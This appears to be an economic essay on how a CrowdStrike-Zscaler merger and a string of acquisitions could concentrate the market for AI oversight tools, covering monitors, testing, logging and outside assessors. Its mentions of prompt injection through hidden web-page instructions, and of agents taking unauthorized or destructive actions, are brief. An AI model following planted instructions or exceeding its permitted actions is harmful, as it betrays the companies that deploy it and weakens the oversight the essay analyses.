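On market shares alone, regulators would have little reason to object to a merger of Zscaler and CrowdStrike in endpoint security. Zscaler is not an endpoint vendor, and its closest business to that market is Red Canary, which it bought in 2025. Red Canary sells managed detection and response, a service in which outside specialists watch for attacks on a customer's systems. Forrester's *Zscaler Snatches Up Red Canary* called it a leader in that field, where CrowdStrike sells Falcon Complete, so the companies would compete directly in managed services. If regulators counted Red Canary as 0.5% of endpoint sales and CrowdStrike as 17.8%, the merger would add only about 18 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration.

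Red Canary was already sending business to CrowdStrike. In August 2025, Zscaler (2025) announced that the two would help customers move from older endpoint products to Falcon. Competing endpoint vendors had already lost some of Zscaler's support before the merger, so the merger's own effect on them is smaller.

Under their 2023 guidelines, American regulators can also object to mergers that remove a likely future competitor, limit competitors' access to a product they need, or strengthen an already dominant company. The best evidence on future competition is Chaudhry's statement in Alspach's *Zscaler CEO* (2026) that, to protect AI agents separately, each company would have had to build products in the other's area.

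Chaudhry meant this as a reason to merge, but a regulator could read it as an admission that the merger prevents two new competitors from appearing. Zscaler has about 10,000 customers, including those it shares with CrowdStrike, so unlike most startups, it could have introduced an endpoint product to a large audience. Still, building a few tools that overlap with CrowdStrike's is much easier than building a full EDR product, and nothing Chaudhry said implies that Zscaler planned one. The evidence for lost competition is stronger in AI agent security, which both companies were entering anyway.

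### How the merger could make entry harder

The merger would strengthen CrowdStrike's hold on distribution. Daniel Bernard, its chief business officer, plans to offer Zscaler's products through Falcon Flex to the 100,000 organizations he says use CrowdStrike. He expects to enter network security "in first place" (Alspach, *CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard On Entering Network Security 'In First Place'*, 2026). Bernard also says that AI speeds up software development but that winning the trust of customers and resellers still takes years. If he is right, faster development will help newcomers less than we might expect, because more companies will be able to build a good product but few will have the means to sell it.

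A startup with a better endpoint product could still lose to a company that sells endpoint and network security under one contract. The startup could try to match the offer by partnering with a network security company, but Zscaler, the obvious candidate, would belong to its competitor. The headline quotation in Kelly's *'Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale'* (2026) suggests that few comparable companies are left to buy.

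Bernard told Otto that other software makers would still be able to build tools for CrowdStrike's platform. Forrester's *Palo Alto Networks Enters The Identity Security Market*, about Palo Alto Networks' $25 billion purchase of CyberArk, predicted that existing technical connections between identity vendors would survive but that their business partnerships would come under strain. Similarly, Zscaler might keep working with other companies' sensors while its salespeople recommend Falcon.

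The merged company would also have more data. Chaudhry says that CrowdStrike and Zscaler together hold "80-plus percent" of the telemetry that AI agents need for security work, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at that figure. Kurtz says CrowdStrike's own security models will learn from network data after the merger. A smaller vendor could combine the same kinds of records with a customer's permission, but it would have to arrange access that CrowdStrike would already have.

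These effects would appear in the HHI only if CrowdStrike won more endpoint customers after the deal closes. If its share rose from 17.8% to 22.8% and every other vendor's share fell in proportion, the HHI would rise from the estimated 2024 level of about 1,270 points to about 1,360.

The merger could increase competition among the largest vendors. Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft already sell both endpoint and network security, and Kerravala considers the merged company a serious long-term threat to Palo Alto. In Alspach's *CrowdStrike-Zscaler Deal Is A 'Defining Moment' For Cybersecurity Market* (2026), Cesar Enciso, who heads a company that sells security products, predicts that the deal will push other vendors to innovate and that customers will benefit. Justin Tibbs of the reseller Presidio expects those vendors to respond with large acquisitions. Resellers stand to earn money from the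 merger, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it will help customers. But both predictions could come true if three or four broad vendors compete harder with each other while new ones find it more difficult to join them.

### Who has bought AI oversight companies

Several of the same vendors have been buying AI oversight companies since 2024. In the table, "reported" means the price comes from press accounts.

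| Announced | Buyer | Target | Price | What the target's product does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Not announced | Tests AI models and filters their inputs and outputs |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million to $700 million, reported | Scans models for malicious code, tests them and monitors them in use |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million, reported | Monitors employees' use of AI tools and blocks data leaks |
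| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Tests AI applications and blocks harmful inputs and outputs |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | About $260 million, reported | Detects malicious prompts and filters responses |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million, reported | Blocks prompt injection and tests AI applications |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Not announced | Finds a company's AI systems and attacks them to reveal weak points |
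| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Not announced | Tests AI applications before release |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | About $400 million, reported | Tests AI agents, then monitors them and blocks threats |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | About $100 million, reported | Attacks AI agents to reveal weak points |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Maps AI agents and checks their actions against company rules |

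The eight purchases with a known or reported price totaled a little under $3 billion, about a fifteenth of the price of Zscaler. Large vendors can therefore buy most of the specialists in this field for much less than the price of one established security company.

Three major endpoint vendors, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, bought five of the eleven companies in the table. Cisco, Check Point, F5 and Zscaler bought another five. These four mainly sell networking or network security products, though some also offer endpoint protection. OpenAI, the only model developer in the table, now owns a tool that customers use to test its models. Microsoft, the largest endpoint vendor, bought none of the eleven and has instead built monitoring features into its own platforms.

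CrowdStrike has built much of its AI oversight range through acquisitions. It bought Pangea to build AI detection and response, a product that applies the EDR approach to prompts, models and AI agents. In November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) listed it alongside a second product that tests AI agents before release and then monitors them, which is close to what Fiddler does.

Fiddler helps developers test models and settings to find the combination with the lowest risk. If an AI agent breaks a rule, they can find the processing step that went wrong. Once the agent is in use, Fiddler's Centor models filter malicious prompts and harmful output. Fiddler says the filtering adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request (Deutscher, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, 2026).

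Dreadnode tests AI agents by attacking them with more than 100 techniques. It also looks for weak points in the servers that connect AI agents to their tools and ranks the problems by severity. CrowdStrike plans to use Dreadnode's findings in Falcon Guardian, which maps a customer's AI agents and checks whether they meet security standards. Alongside the deals, CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch that lets an administrator shut down an AI agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting.

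If the Zscaler deal closes, CrowdStrike will also get SPLX, which Zscaler bought to secure AI systems throughout their development and use. CrowdStrike would then own three businesses that test AI systems for weaknesses: SPLX, Fiddler and Dreadnode. The merger would barely change concentration in endpoint security, but it would combine direct competitors in AI testing.

A simple calculation illustrates how much repeated small purchases could raise concentration. If the eleven companies in the table had equal sales and no other competitors, their HHI would have been about 910 before the purchases. With the companies grouped by buyer, the HHI would be about 1,570, and it would be about 2,070 once CrowdStrike owned SPLX. The true level must be lower because many other companies sell AI oversight tools. None of the individual purchases would look large next to the Zscaler deal, and some may escape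 advance review because American law generally requires companies to notify the agencies only of deals worth more than about $130 million. Dreadnode's reported price is below that.

Palo Alto Networks also agreed to pay $3.35 billion for a larger company, Chronosphere, whose software collects and analyzes records of how computer systems are running. Forrester's *Paying To Observe It All* says one motive was to see what AI agents are doing, because a vendor can't secure an agent whose activity it can't observe. The table leaves Chronosphere out because it is not an oversight specialist, but the purchase suggests that some vendors will get their monitoring data from general-purpose software.

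F5's purchase of Zenity resembles CrowdStrike's deals on a smaller scale. Deutscher reports that F5 will integrate Zenity's product with its own networking and security software and expects its network telemetry to improve the models Zenity uses to catch malicious activity. F5 forecasts that Zenity will add $20 million to its revenue this fiscal year. If the deal closes in April 2027, the $20 million would cover about six months, so F5 is paying roughly 17 times Zenity's yearly sales. At that price, F5 must expect rapid growth, a substantial benefit to its other products, or both. It has warned investors that the integration work will lower its profit margins in the meantime.

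### Whether buyouts encourage new competitors

High acquisition prices might lead investors to fund more startups. In that case, acquisitions could increase competition even though each one removes an independent company.

Suppose a startup costs investors $20 million and has a 10% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, it will be worth $150 million as an independent company or $300 million to a large vendor. Without the possibility of a sale, the investment has an expected value of $15 million, so nobody funds it. The possibility of a sale raises the expected value to $30 million, so investors fund it. But if a successful company were worth $250 million on its own, investors would fund it anyway, because a 10% chance of $250 million is worth $25 million. The sale would then remove a company that could have kept competing.

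Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov found evidence for the optimistic view in *R&D and the Incentives from Merger and Acquisition Activity* (2013). Small companies did more research when acquisitions were common in their industry, because a successful project could make them attractive targets. Large companies had less reason to do their own research, since they could buy a small company that had succeeded.

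In *Kill Zone* (2020), Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found the opposite around several large software purchases by Facebook and Google. Over the following three years, investment in startups similar to the acquired company fell by more than 40% relative to the rest of the software industry. The economists argue that people don't switch to a new product if they expect a large platform to buy it and add its features. Having fewer early users makes the startup less valuable, which discourages investors. The result rests on a small number of purchases, mostly of products unlike corporate security tools. But the mechanism could apply here, because companies already prefer to have fewer vendors and may wait for CrowdStrike or Microsoft to offer what a startup sells.

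So far, the AI oversight purchases don't seem to have deterred investors. After Palo Alto announced the Protect AI deal in April 2025, Noma Security, which makes tools for securing AI agents, raised $100 million that July. Irregular, which tests AI models for their developers, announced $80 million in September. Zenity's investors also did well, since F5's price was about $200 million, or 40%, above the startup's previous valuation. These cases are consistent with buyouts attracting investment, but fast-growing demand for AI security might have attracted it anyway. Funding also doesn't show that a startup can survive as an independent competitor.

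Shahar Cohen, who runs the technology investment fund Lucid Capital, fears it will become harder to do so. He told Globes that the Zscaler deal could hurt Israel's security industry by reinforcing companies' preference for buying many products from one large provider. Globes calls this speculative and notes that startups with unusual technology could become more attractive targets. Both could happen at once, with investors funding many new companies that have little prospect except being acquired.

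The buyer's identity also matters. When F5 bought Zenity, its investors got their return and customers kept a seller of AI monitors that no large endpoint vendor owned. A sale to CrowdStrike would also have rewarded Zenity's investors, but it would have put the product under the same owner as Pangea and Fiddler. A product sold to a buyer outside the endpoint market may still end up with an endpoint vendor. SPLX had belonged to Zscaler for only about a year when CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler.

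## Would AI oversight tooling concentrate in the same way?

Large vendors have bought some of the best-known makers of AI oversight tools, but many independent ones remain. The Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools for securing AI agents on November 20, 2026. Larger companies had acquired or already owned 28 of them, and 42 were at least partly open source. The table combines these counts with a more detailed breakdown from the Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026).

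| What the tools do | Tools, October 24 | Tools, November 20 | At least partly open source, October | Acquired, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a company's AI agents and enforce rules as they run | 12 | 23 | 8% | 17% |
| Filter prompts and outputs | 16 | 17 | 31% | 38% |
| Control which outside tools an AI agent can reach | 14 | 17 | 79% | 7% |
| Attack or test AI systems | 14 | 16 | 64% | 29% |
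| Manage AI agents' identities and permissions | 15 | 16 | 13% | 27% |
| Log and trace what AI agents did | 12 | 13 | 75% | 50% |

In four weeks, one directory nearly doubled its list of tools that enforce rules on running AI agents. The directory is still in beta, so it was probably adding products that already existed.

The number of tools is a poor measure of concentration. If all 102 had equal sales, the HHI would be 98. If one had half of all sales and the rest split the other half equally, it would be about 2,525. Sales are hard to estimate from outside because many vendors don't publish prices. In October, the index listed no public price for 38 of the 62 tools that weren't purely open source.

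In June 2025, Gartner forecast that tools for supervising AI agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. At that share, they would match the $18 billion endpoint security market if companies spent $120 billion to $180 billion a year on agentic AI. The forecast is old for such a young field. In a Gartner poll a month earlier, only 28% of 147 technology executives had deployed any AI agents.

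Gartner also expects companies to need oversight tools that don't belong to any one AI platform. A cloud provider can supervise the AI agents it hosts, but those agents call tools and hand work to other agents outside its platform. The Hacker News quotes Gartner's call for a "neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" that covers all providers. Gartner predicts that by 2029 independent tools will replace almost half of the older systems protecting AI agents in more than 70% of organizations, according to Holistic AI. Vendors of such tools wrote both accounts and had a commercial incentive to choose these quotations.

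If a company has 60% of its AI agents on one platform, 25% on another and 15% on a third, a task that passes through two agents chosen at random stays on one platform only 45% of the time (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²). With three agents, the figure falls to 24%. Real companies probably keep more of their workflows on one platform than this, but a monitor that covers only one platform will still miss parts of many tasks.

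A company that wants the same rules on every AI platform has a reason to buy oversight tools from a single cross-platform vendor. If most companies chose the same vendor, the market would be highly concentrated but still independent of the AI platforms.

### Five premises

The argument that AI oversight will concentrate as endpoint security did has five premises:

1. A monitor improves with every customer's data, so the largest vendor will have the best one.
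2. Buyers prefer one integrated vendor to several specialists.
3. Established vendors can add a monitor to the sensors and contracts their customers already have.
4. Monitors have high fixed costs, which large vendors can spread over more customers.
5. Whoever controls access to an AI system can favor its own monitor.

Each premise is a separate reason to expect concentration, so the argument can hold even if one or two are false. But the premises don't all favor the same companies. Existing sensors help CrowdStrike and Microsoft, while control of access helps model developers and cloud providers. AI oversight could therefore become concentrated in different companies from those that lead endpoint security.

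*On The Precipice*, an essay by a security entrepreneur who blogs as indiscretemusings, accepts most of this as an account of the past. It attributes large security vendors' success to distribution, data and the cost of connecting products to each other, then argues that AI is weakening all three advantages. The entrepreneur is building an AI security company and admits to being heavily biased, but some of the essay's objections hold up.

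### Learning across customers

Some attacks on AI systems recur. A web page with hidden instructions that fools one company's AI agent may fool another's, so a vendor that has seen it once can protect its other customers. CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, quoted in The Hacker News, describes attackers injecting malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations. If 90 randomly chosen organizations had faced the same attack, even a vendor serving 2% of the market would have had an 84% chance of seeing it. If each had faced a different attack, that vendor would have seen about two of the 90, and a vendor serving 20% would have seen about 18.

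Most failures may not involve an attacker. Holistic AI quotes Gartner's prediction that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorized AI agent transactions will come from breaches of a company's own policies, including misguided AI behavior. Many of these breaches will be specific to one company. A $500 refund might be routine at one retailer and forbidden at another, and data from the first would not help a monitor at the second.

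This reduces the value of pooled data. If an attack has already hit ten organizations, a vendor with 20% of the market is 71 percentage points more likely to have seen it than a vendor with 2%. If only a fifth of AI failures recur at other companies, the average gap across all failures is about 14 points. That estimate is probably too low, because some misguided behavior comes from the model itself and may appear at every company that uses it.

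But failures that come from a model mainly give its developer an advantage. An outside vendor that serves 20% of companies sees roughly a fifth of a model's business customers, while the developer could learn from nearly all of them. The outside vendor has the advantage only when comparing several developers' models is useful.

Confidentiality limits both kinds of company. An EDR sensor might record that a program opened a contract, but the record of an AI agent's work might include the contract's text. Some customers won't let anyone keep such records. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes zero data retention, which covers the company's main programming interface and the commercial use of Claude Code. The security startup Arcjet runs some checks, including those for personal data, inside the customer's software so that the data never leaves, as Riley reported in *Arcjet launches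 runtime security to track and control AI agents in production* (2026).

Vendors could still pool descriptions of attacks without sharing the surrounding conversations, much as antivirus companies shared fingerprints of malicious files. They can also pay for examples of attacks. In October 2026 the testing company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 for people who could make AI systems follow hidden instructions, according to the Agent Security Index. A startup with no customers could do the same. Learning across customers will therefore probably give an AI monitoring vendor less of an advantage than it gives an endpoint vendor, unless the monitoring vendor also develops the model.

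### One vendor or several

Jonathan Care of the research firm KuppingerCole helped define the fraud detection market when he worked at Gartner, and he sees AI security developing in the same way (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*). Early fraud vendors sold device identification, rules and behavior analysis separately, but buyers eventually needed to combine the signals and decide on each payment as it happened. Care expects the AI security products that last to be those that decide what an AI agent may do while it is running, using information about whom it is acting for.

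He expects narrower tools to become features of larger products. These include scanners that check AI models for malicious code and most tools that check whether AI systems have safe settings. He says separate prompt injection detectors are "on borrowed time" because gateways and model developers will include the same function. Justin Tibbs of the reseller Presidio told Alspach (2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*) that his company increasingly tries to separate startups with lasting value from those that sell a narrow feature.

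The main objection is that common formats make it easier to use several vendors. OpenTelemetry, for example, is an open standard for collecting records of what software does. A company that already uses it can send records of its AI agents' work to Arcjet without changing its code. It could also send the same records to a competitor, either to try that product or to use both. Arcjet's rules also run on an open-source rules engine, Open Policy Agent, so a customer might be able to move some of them to another vendor.

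Standards for control are less developed. The Hacker News reports that, according to Gartner, oversight tools remain difficult to connect to different AI platforms because standard interfaces are missing. A logging tool can read a copy of the records, so adding a second tool does not affect the AI agent. But a monitor that blocks actions has to finish checking each action before it can proceed, and two monitors may give conflicting results.

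Using two blocking monitors can disrupt a lot of harmless work even if both are good. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and an AI agent needs 20 actions to finish a task, one monitor will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks at least once. Two monitors that make unrelated errors will interrupt 33%. They will also catch more dangerous actions, but many companies will decide that the extra protection isn't worth so many interruptions.

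Open-source tools show a similar divide. They are common among testing and logging tools, but in October only one of the 12 tools that enforced rules on AI agents as they ran was open source. Open source is also an unreliable safeguard against concentration. LLM Guard, a free tool from Protect AI, was archived in July 2026, about a year after Palo Alto Networks announced it was buying Protect AI. Most open-source tools in the index have licenses that let others continue developing them, but someone has to be willing to do so.

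AI could also make it cheaper to change vendors. *On The Precipice* argues that an AI agent can translate security rules from one vendor's format into another's, which used to take engineers months. If so, customers will find it easier to leave any vendor, whether CrowdStrike or a smaller competitor. The essay concedes that established vendors can use the same AI models and deliver new features to a million users overnight.

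It also describes a security chief who buys essential systems from established companies and almost everything else from startups. A monitor that can stop live payments is probably essential, whereas a tool that tests software before release probably isn't. Buyers should therefore prefer an integrated vendor most strongly for monitors that block actions, and much less for testing and logging.

### Sensors and contracts already in place

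Microsoft is already using its endpoint products to find and control AI agents. In May 2026 it began selling Agent 365, a service for managing AI agents, for $15 per user per month or as part of its Microsoft 365 E7 subscription, according to Microsoft (2026). The service uses Defender and Intune, Microsoft's device-management product, to find AI agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people often install without telling their employer.

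Microsoft planned to release previews of two more features in June. One would list the devices, identities and cloud resources connected to each AI agent. The other would let Defender block coding agents that behaved maliciously. A company that already uses Defender could get all this without adding another security vendor.

Many AI agents run on employees' devices. The identity security company Token Security found that 68.6% of the AI agents in its customers' systems were local, according to Hyrax, a software company's blog. Token Security's customers may not be typical, and an agent that someone tried once counts as much as one that works all day. If each cloud-based agent performed ten times as many actions as a local one, cloud-based agents would account for 82% of all actions.

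An endpoint sensor doesn't help much with an AI agent that runs entirely in somebody else's cloud. CrowdStrike gets some records of Claude's activity from Anthropic instead of its own sensor. Those records cover logins, user activity, administrative changes and use of Anthropic's API, according to CrowdStrike's *New Claude Integration Brings Audit Data into the Falcon Platform*. Arcjet can also receive records from Anthropic, without installing anything on the machine where the AI agent runs.

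Security vendors' existing contracts are likely to be a more lasting advantage than their existing sensors. CrowdStrike and a startup may receive the same records from Anthropic, but only the startup must first pass a customer's purchasing process and security review.

Specialists can also move in the other direction. In July 2026, Cyera, which sells data security, agreed to buy Oasis Security for about $1 billion. Oasis manages the accounts and credentials that AI agents use to reach company data. *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes the deal as the largest yet in AI agent security. Cyera then raised $400 million (Deutscher, *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*, 2026).

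In November, Cyera launched its own endpoint product, which prevents data leaks from laptops and workstations (Sugue, 2026, *Cyera adds AI agents & endpoint tools to Omni platform*). The product is not full EDR, but Cyera may not need full EDR to follow what AI agents do with sensitive data. CrowdStrike's sensor gives it a head start on laptops, but a well-funded competitor can build a narrower sensor.

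### The cost of building a monitor

An EDR vendor needs a sensor that can run safely on millions of devices and specialists who study new attacks. A basic AI monitor costs much less to build. Pretxt launched one in November 2026 after raising $5 million (Wheatley, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*, 2026). Many monitors use a second AI model to judge the first, but Pretxt uses a more predictable system that compares actions with a company's rules. Pretxt says its system is up to 60 times faster.

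A vendor may not need CrowdStrike's size to build a fast monitor. Kurtz claims speed as one of CrowdStrike's advantages. He told investors that customers need decisions in milliseconds, according to Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike* (2026), and CrowdStrike uses its own small language models as well as large ones. But Lasso Security, a startup that raised $30 million in September, says its system makes decisions in under five milliseconds on ordinary processors, according to the Agent Security Index. That figure is Lasso's own measurement, and a fast decision can still be wrong.

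A startup that wants an AI model to judge each action can rent one. Renting replaces a large fixed cost with a charge for each check, which helps small vendors most. In a hypothetical example, developing and maintaining a specialized model costs $10 million a year, plus $0.50 per thousand checks. Renting costs $2.50 per thousand checks, and each AI agent needs 1,000 checks a day.

| AI agents monitored | Yearly cost with a rented model | Yearly cost with its own model |
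|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.9 million | $10.2 million |
| 13,700 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 100,000 | $91 million | $28 million |

The startup can enter the market by renting a model it couldn't afford to build. But if it keeps renting as it grows, it will eventually pay about three times as much as a large vendor with its own model. It can switch to its own model if it grows quickly enough. Until then, it may be renting from a developer that also sells a monitor and can raise the price. Several vendors may also rent the same model, which matters more for resilience than for market shares.

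Investors are funding new companies, but in fewer, larger deals. In the third quarter of 2026, 62 cybersecurity startups raised a total of $1.16 billion in early rounds, according to Pinpoint figures that Care cited in his interview with Zorz. The average was about $19 million, nearly four times what Pretxt raised. Overall funding rose by about half from the previous quarter, while the number of deals fell at every stage. Cyera's $400 million round was about a third as large as all 62 early rounds combined.

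In November, another data security company, Sentra, raised $150 million to control what corporate data AI agents can reach (Riley, 2026, *Sentra raises $150M to control what AI agents can reach*). Companies with this much money can build sales teams and buy smaller rivals. High fixed costs are therefore a weak reason to expect the endpoint vendors to win, but a somewhat better reason to expect a few well-funded companies to outgrow the rest, because winning customers' trust costs more than building the first version of a monitor.

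### Control of access to AI agents' records

A monitor needs a trace, the record of what an AI agent received, did and produced. When a company builds its own AI application, it sends the prompts and receives the responses, so it can copy both to any monitor it chooses. But when employees use an AI developer's finished product, the developer may hold the only complete trace.

Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026) says that until recently, companies' security teams could see little of what happened inside AI tools. Palo Alto was promoting its new connection to Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface that lets Anthropic's business customers retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic announced 28 security products that could use the interface. The number has since passed 100, according to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and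 compliance tools* (2026). The list includes CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and many startups.

The amount of information available depends on how a company uses Claude:

| Use of Claude | What the Compliance API provides |
|---|---|
| Chats in Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations | Chats, uploaded files and projects |
| Claude Code in its desktop and command-line versions, with a Claude Enterprise account | Prompts, responses and tool calls |
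| Applications that customers build on Anthropic's programming interface | Administrative and similar events, without prompts or responses |
| Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud | No session transcripts when coverage began |

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists the records for Claude Enterprise, and its *Compliance API FAQ* describes the limits for customers' own applications. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that other companies' clouds are excluded. This exclusion doesn't necessarily prevent monitoring, because the cloud provider or the customer may keep separate logs.

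Hyrax reports that the interface provides no transcripts for customers with zero data retention, and that it lists sessions but leaves their contents empty for customers that manage their own encryption keys. An auditor who checked only that the sessions were there could mistake the list for a complete record.

The Compliance API retrieves records after the fact, too late to stop an AI agent from deleting a database. Anthropic also offers inference hooks, which send prompts to a customer's security server before the model processes them. The server can reject any prompt, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*. Claude Code customers can also use OpenTelemetry to send records to their own systems as activity happens. Outside vendors therefore have several ways to monitor Claude, but Anthropic's own auto mode comes with Claude Code, usually at no extra charge.

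OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. This text could be especially useful for oversight because it may explain why an AI agent took a dangerous action. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that customers can get only a summary or an encrypted copy. A monitor that OpenAI ran itself could potentially use the original. Access to the reasoning wouldn't always make a monitor better, since Anthropic deliberately withholds the AI agent's explanations from auto mode. But outside vendors can't find out how much the reasoning would help them without access to it.

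Developers also have a commercial reason to cooperate with outside monitors, because a bank that can't monitor an AI product may refuse to buy it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to show how far such cooperation might go. In the model, the developer chooses how much evidence about its system to provide, and the customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Providing more evidence costs the developer money and makes penalties for harm more likely, so the developer provides only the minimum needed to make the sale.

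Switching costs raise the chance of harm in the model. A customer that can't easily leave gains less from discovering a problem, so it monitors less, and the developer then does less to prevent harm. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer takes no precautions, 37% when switching is hard, and 27% when switching is easier.

Customers can also demand more evidence before they buy. The example sets the required evidence at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is raised to 0.5 while switching remains hard, the same equations give a chance of harm of about 19%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a firm demand for access when buying could matter more than the freedom to leave later. Such a demand would also help keep independent monitors in business.

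Cloud providers can favor their own products less obviously, by giving other companies' AI agents a more basic service. Microsoft's Agent 365 can list agents built on Amazon's and Google's platforms, and Microsoft planned to add basic controls such as stopping or deleting them. But premium features may vary with the type of agent, its platform and how well it is integrated, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). Some of that difference is unavoidable because Microsoft knows its own platform better. Even so, customers may get the best monitoring for agents they build with Microsoft.

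OpenAI is doing something similar with testing. When it announced that it was buying Promptfoo, OpenAI said security testing would become a native part of Frontier, its platform for companies that build AI agents. It also promised to continue the open-source version of Promptfoo. A company that builds on Frontier will have a testing tool from the start, and an independent vendor will have to persuade it that a second one is worth paying for.

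Kurtz expects model developers to leave most security to companies like his. He told investors that people once predicted cloud providers would supply all cloud security, but that this "didn't happen". CrowdStrike instead became a partner of Amazon's cloud business. He is right that cloud providers didn't take over cloud security, but two of the largest now compete in it. Google has since agreed to buy the cloud security company Wiz, and Microsoft sells security for its own cloud and for others.

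Control of access is the best reason to expect concentration in AI oversight, though it mostly applies to AI agents inside a developer's or cloud provider's own products. Microsoft has a stronger position with Windows than these providers have with AI, because a company can't easily move thousands of laptops to another operating system. But many companies could use models from several developers, and those that build their own applications can record much of the AI activity themselves.

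### Four possible outcomes

If endpoint vendors absorbed AI monitoring completely, each company would buy its AI monitoring tool from the vendor that already protected its laptops. The market would then be moderately concentrated, with the same shares as endpoint security and an HHI of about 1,270 on the 2024 estimate.

If model developers and cloud providers bundled monitors with their products instead, concentration would depend on their market shares. If three developers had 40%, 30% and 20% of the market, ten small ones had 1% each, and every customer used its developer's monitor, the HHI for monitors would be 2,910. Bundling could therefore concentrate the market much more than absorption by endpoint vendors would, even though it would reduce CrowdStrike's influence.

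The market would stay fragmented only if customers kept using different tools for different jobs. The current number of startups is weak evidence that this will happen, because young markets often have many sellers. Shared formats and free software are better evidence, but mainly for testing and logging tools.

A small group of accredited assessors would be a different kind of outcome, because assessors are people who examine developers' models, not software that companies install. Few developers need a detailed outside examination of the most capable models. If six developers each bought two assessments a year, there would be 12 contracts. If each assessor needed four contracts a year to pay its specialists, the market could support at most three assessors. Accreditation would add costs and might make it even harder for a newcomer to win its first contract.

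Different kinds of AI oversight tooling will probably have different outcomes:

| Kind of tooling | Likeliest outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors for AI agents on employees' devices | Endpoint vendors absorb most of the market | Moderate |
| Monitors for AI agents in the cloud | Developers and cloud providers supply basic monitoring, and a few cross-platform vendors serve large companies | Moderate |
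| Testing tools | The market stays fragmented, though some developers include a tool with their platforms | Moderate |
| Logging tools | Cloud providers and general software-monitoring companies absorb most paid products | Low |
| Outside assessors | A few recognized firms do most of the work | Low |
| In-house monitoring | Developers continue to build and control it | High |

Monitors on employees' devices are the closest equivalent to EDR. Endpoint vendors already have access to the devices, and few companies will want two products that block actions on the same laptop. AI developers could still win part of this market because a monitor inside Claude Code has more information about what the user asked for than an endpoint sensor does.

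Small companies that run AI agents in the cloud will often accept whatever monitor comes with the platform. Large companies that use several platforms have more reason to pay for a separate monitor that covers all of them. CrowdStrike could sell one, but it would compete with companies such as Cyera, and its sensor would help less in the cloud than it does on laptops.

Testing tools will probably remain more varied. A customer can run a second test without slowing down the AI agent, and free tools are common. Logging is also easy to spread over several tools, but half of the logging tools in the October index were recorded as acquired. One of the buyers was Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems in general. The companies that buy up logging tools may therefore be neither endpoint vendors nor AI developers.

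The prediction for outside assessors depends heavily on whether governments and large customers require outside assessments. If they don't, there may be too little work even for a few firms, but if they require them for thousands of ordinary AI applications, the market could support many more.

### Evidence that would distinguish the outcomes

Several developments over the next two or three years would show which outcome is becoming more likely.

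| Development | Outcome it would support |
|---|---|
| Companies buy monitors for cloud-based AI agents from the vendor that protects their laptops, even when better-rated specialists cost the same | Absorption by endpoint vendors |
| Developers' own monitors use records that competitors can't get, or developers restrict access after they start charging for a monitor | Bundling by developers and cloud providers |
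| Large companies regularly replace one monitor with another, and several independent vendors keep growing without selling themselves | Lasting fragmentation |
| Governments, insurers or large customers accept assessments only from an approved list of firms | A few accredited assessors |

Microsoft's results will be hard to interpret because it sells endpoint security, cloud services and AI agents. Strong sales of Agent 365 would fit both absorption and bundling, so it would be more useful to know which customers use it. If companies that run Defender on their laptops but build their AI agents on Amazon's cloud choose Agent 365, Microsoft's position in endpoint security is probably helping sales. If nearly all the customers build their agents with Microsoft's own tools, control of the platform is the better explanation. Sales of the $15 standalone version would also be more informative than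 the number of people whose E7 subscription includes Agent 365, because some of them may never use it.

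## What concentration does to the independence of overseers

Having more sellers usually lowers prices and improves products, but it doesn't guarantee honest oversight, because the company that buys an assessment is sometimes the one being assessed. An overseer is independent if it can report unwelcome findings without losing pay, access or its job. That depends on who pays it, who owns it and who lets it see the evidence.

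An overseer can be independent in one respect but not in another. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, yet anyone can run the free version without asking OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no money from AI companies, but it can examine their internal systems only with their permission.

Independence matters most for the people who assess model developers and for the tools that customers use to compare developers' models. It matters less when companies monitor their own AI agents, because they usually want to hear about failures.

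### Why more assessors may not help

Suppose an assessor has three clients that each provide a third of its income. A harsh report on one of them puts that third at risk, however many other assessors there are. More competitors may even increase the risk, because an annoyed client has more places to go. The table shows the income an assessor can expect to lose by writing one harsh report.

| Number of equal clients | If 20% of criticized clients leave | If 80% leave |
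|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% of income | 27% of income |
| 60 | 0.3% of income | 1.3% of income |

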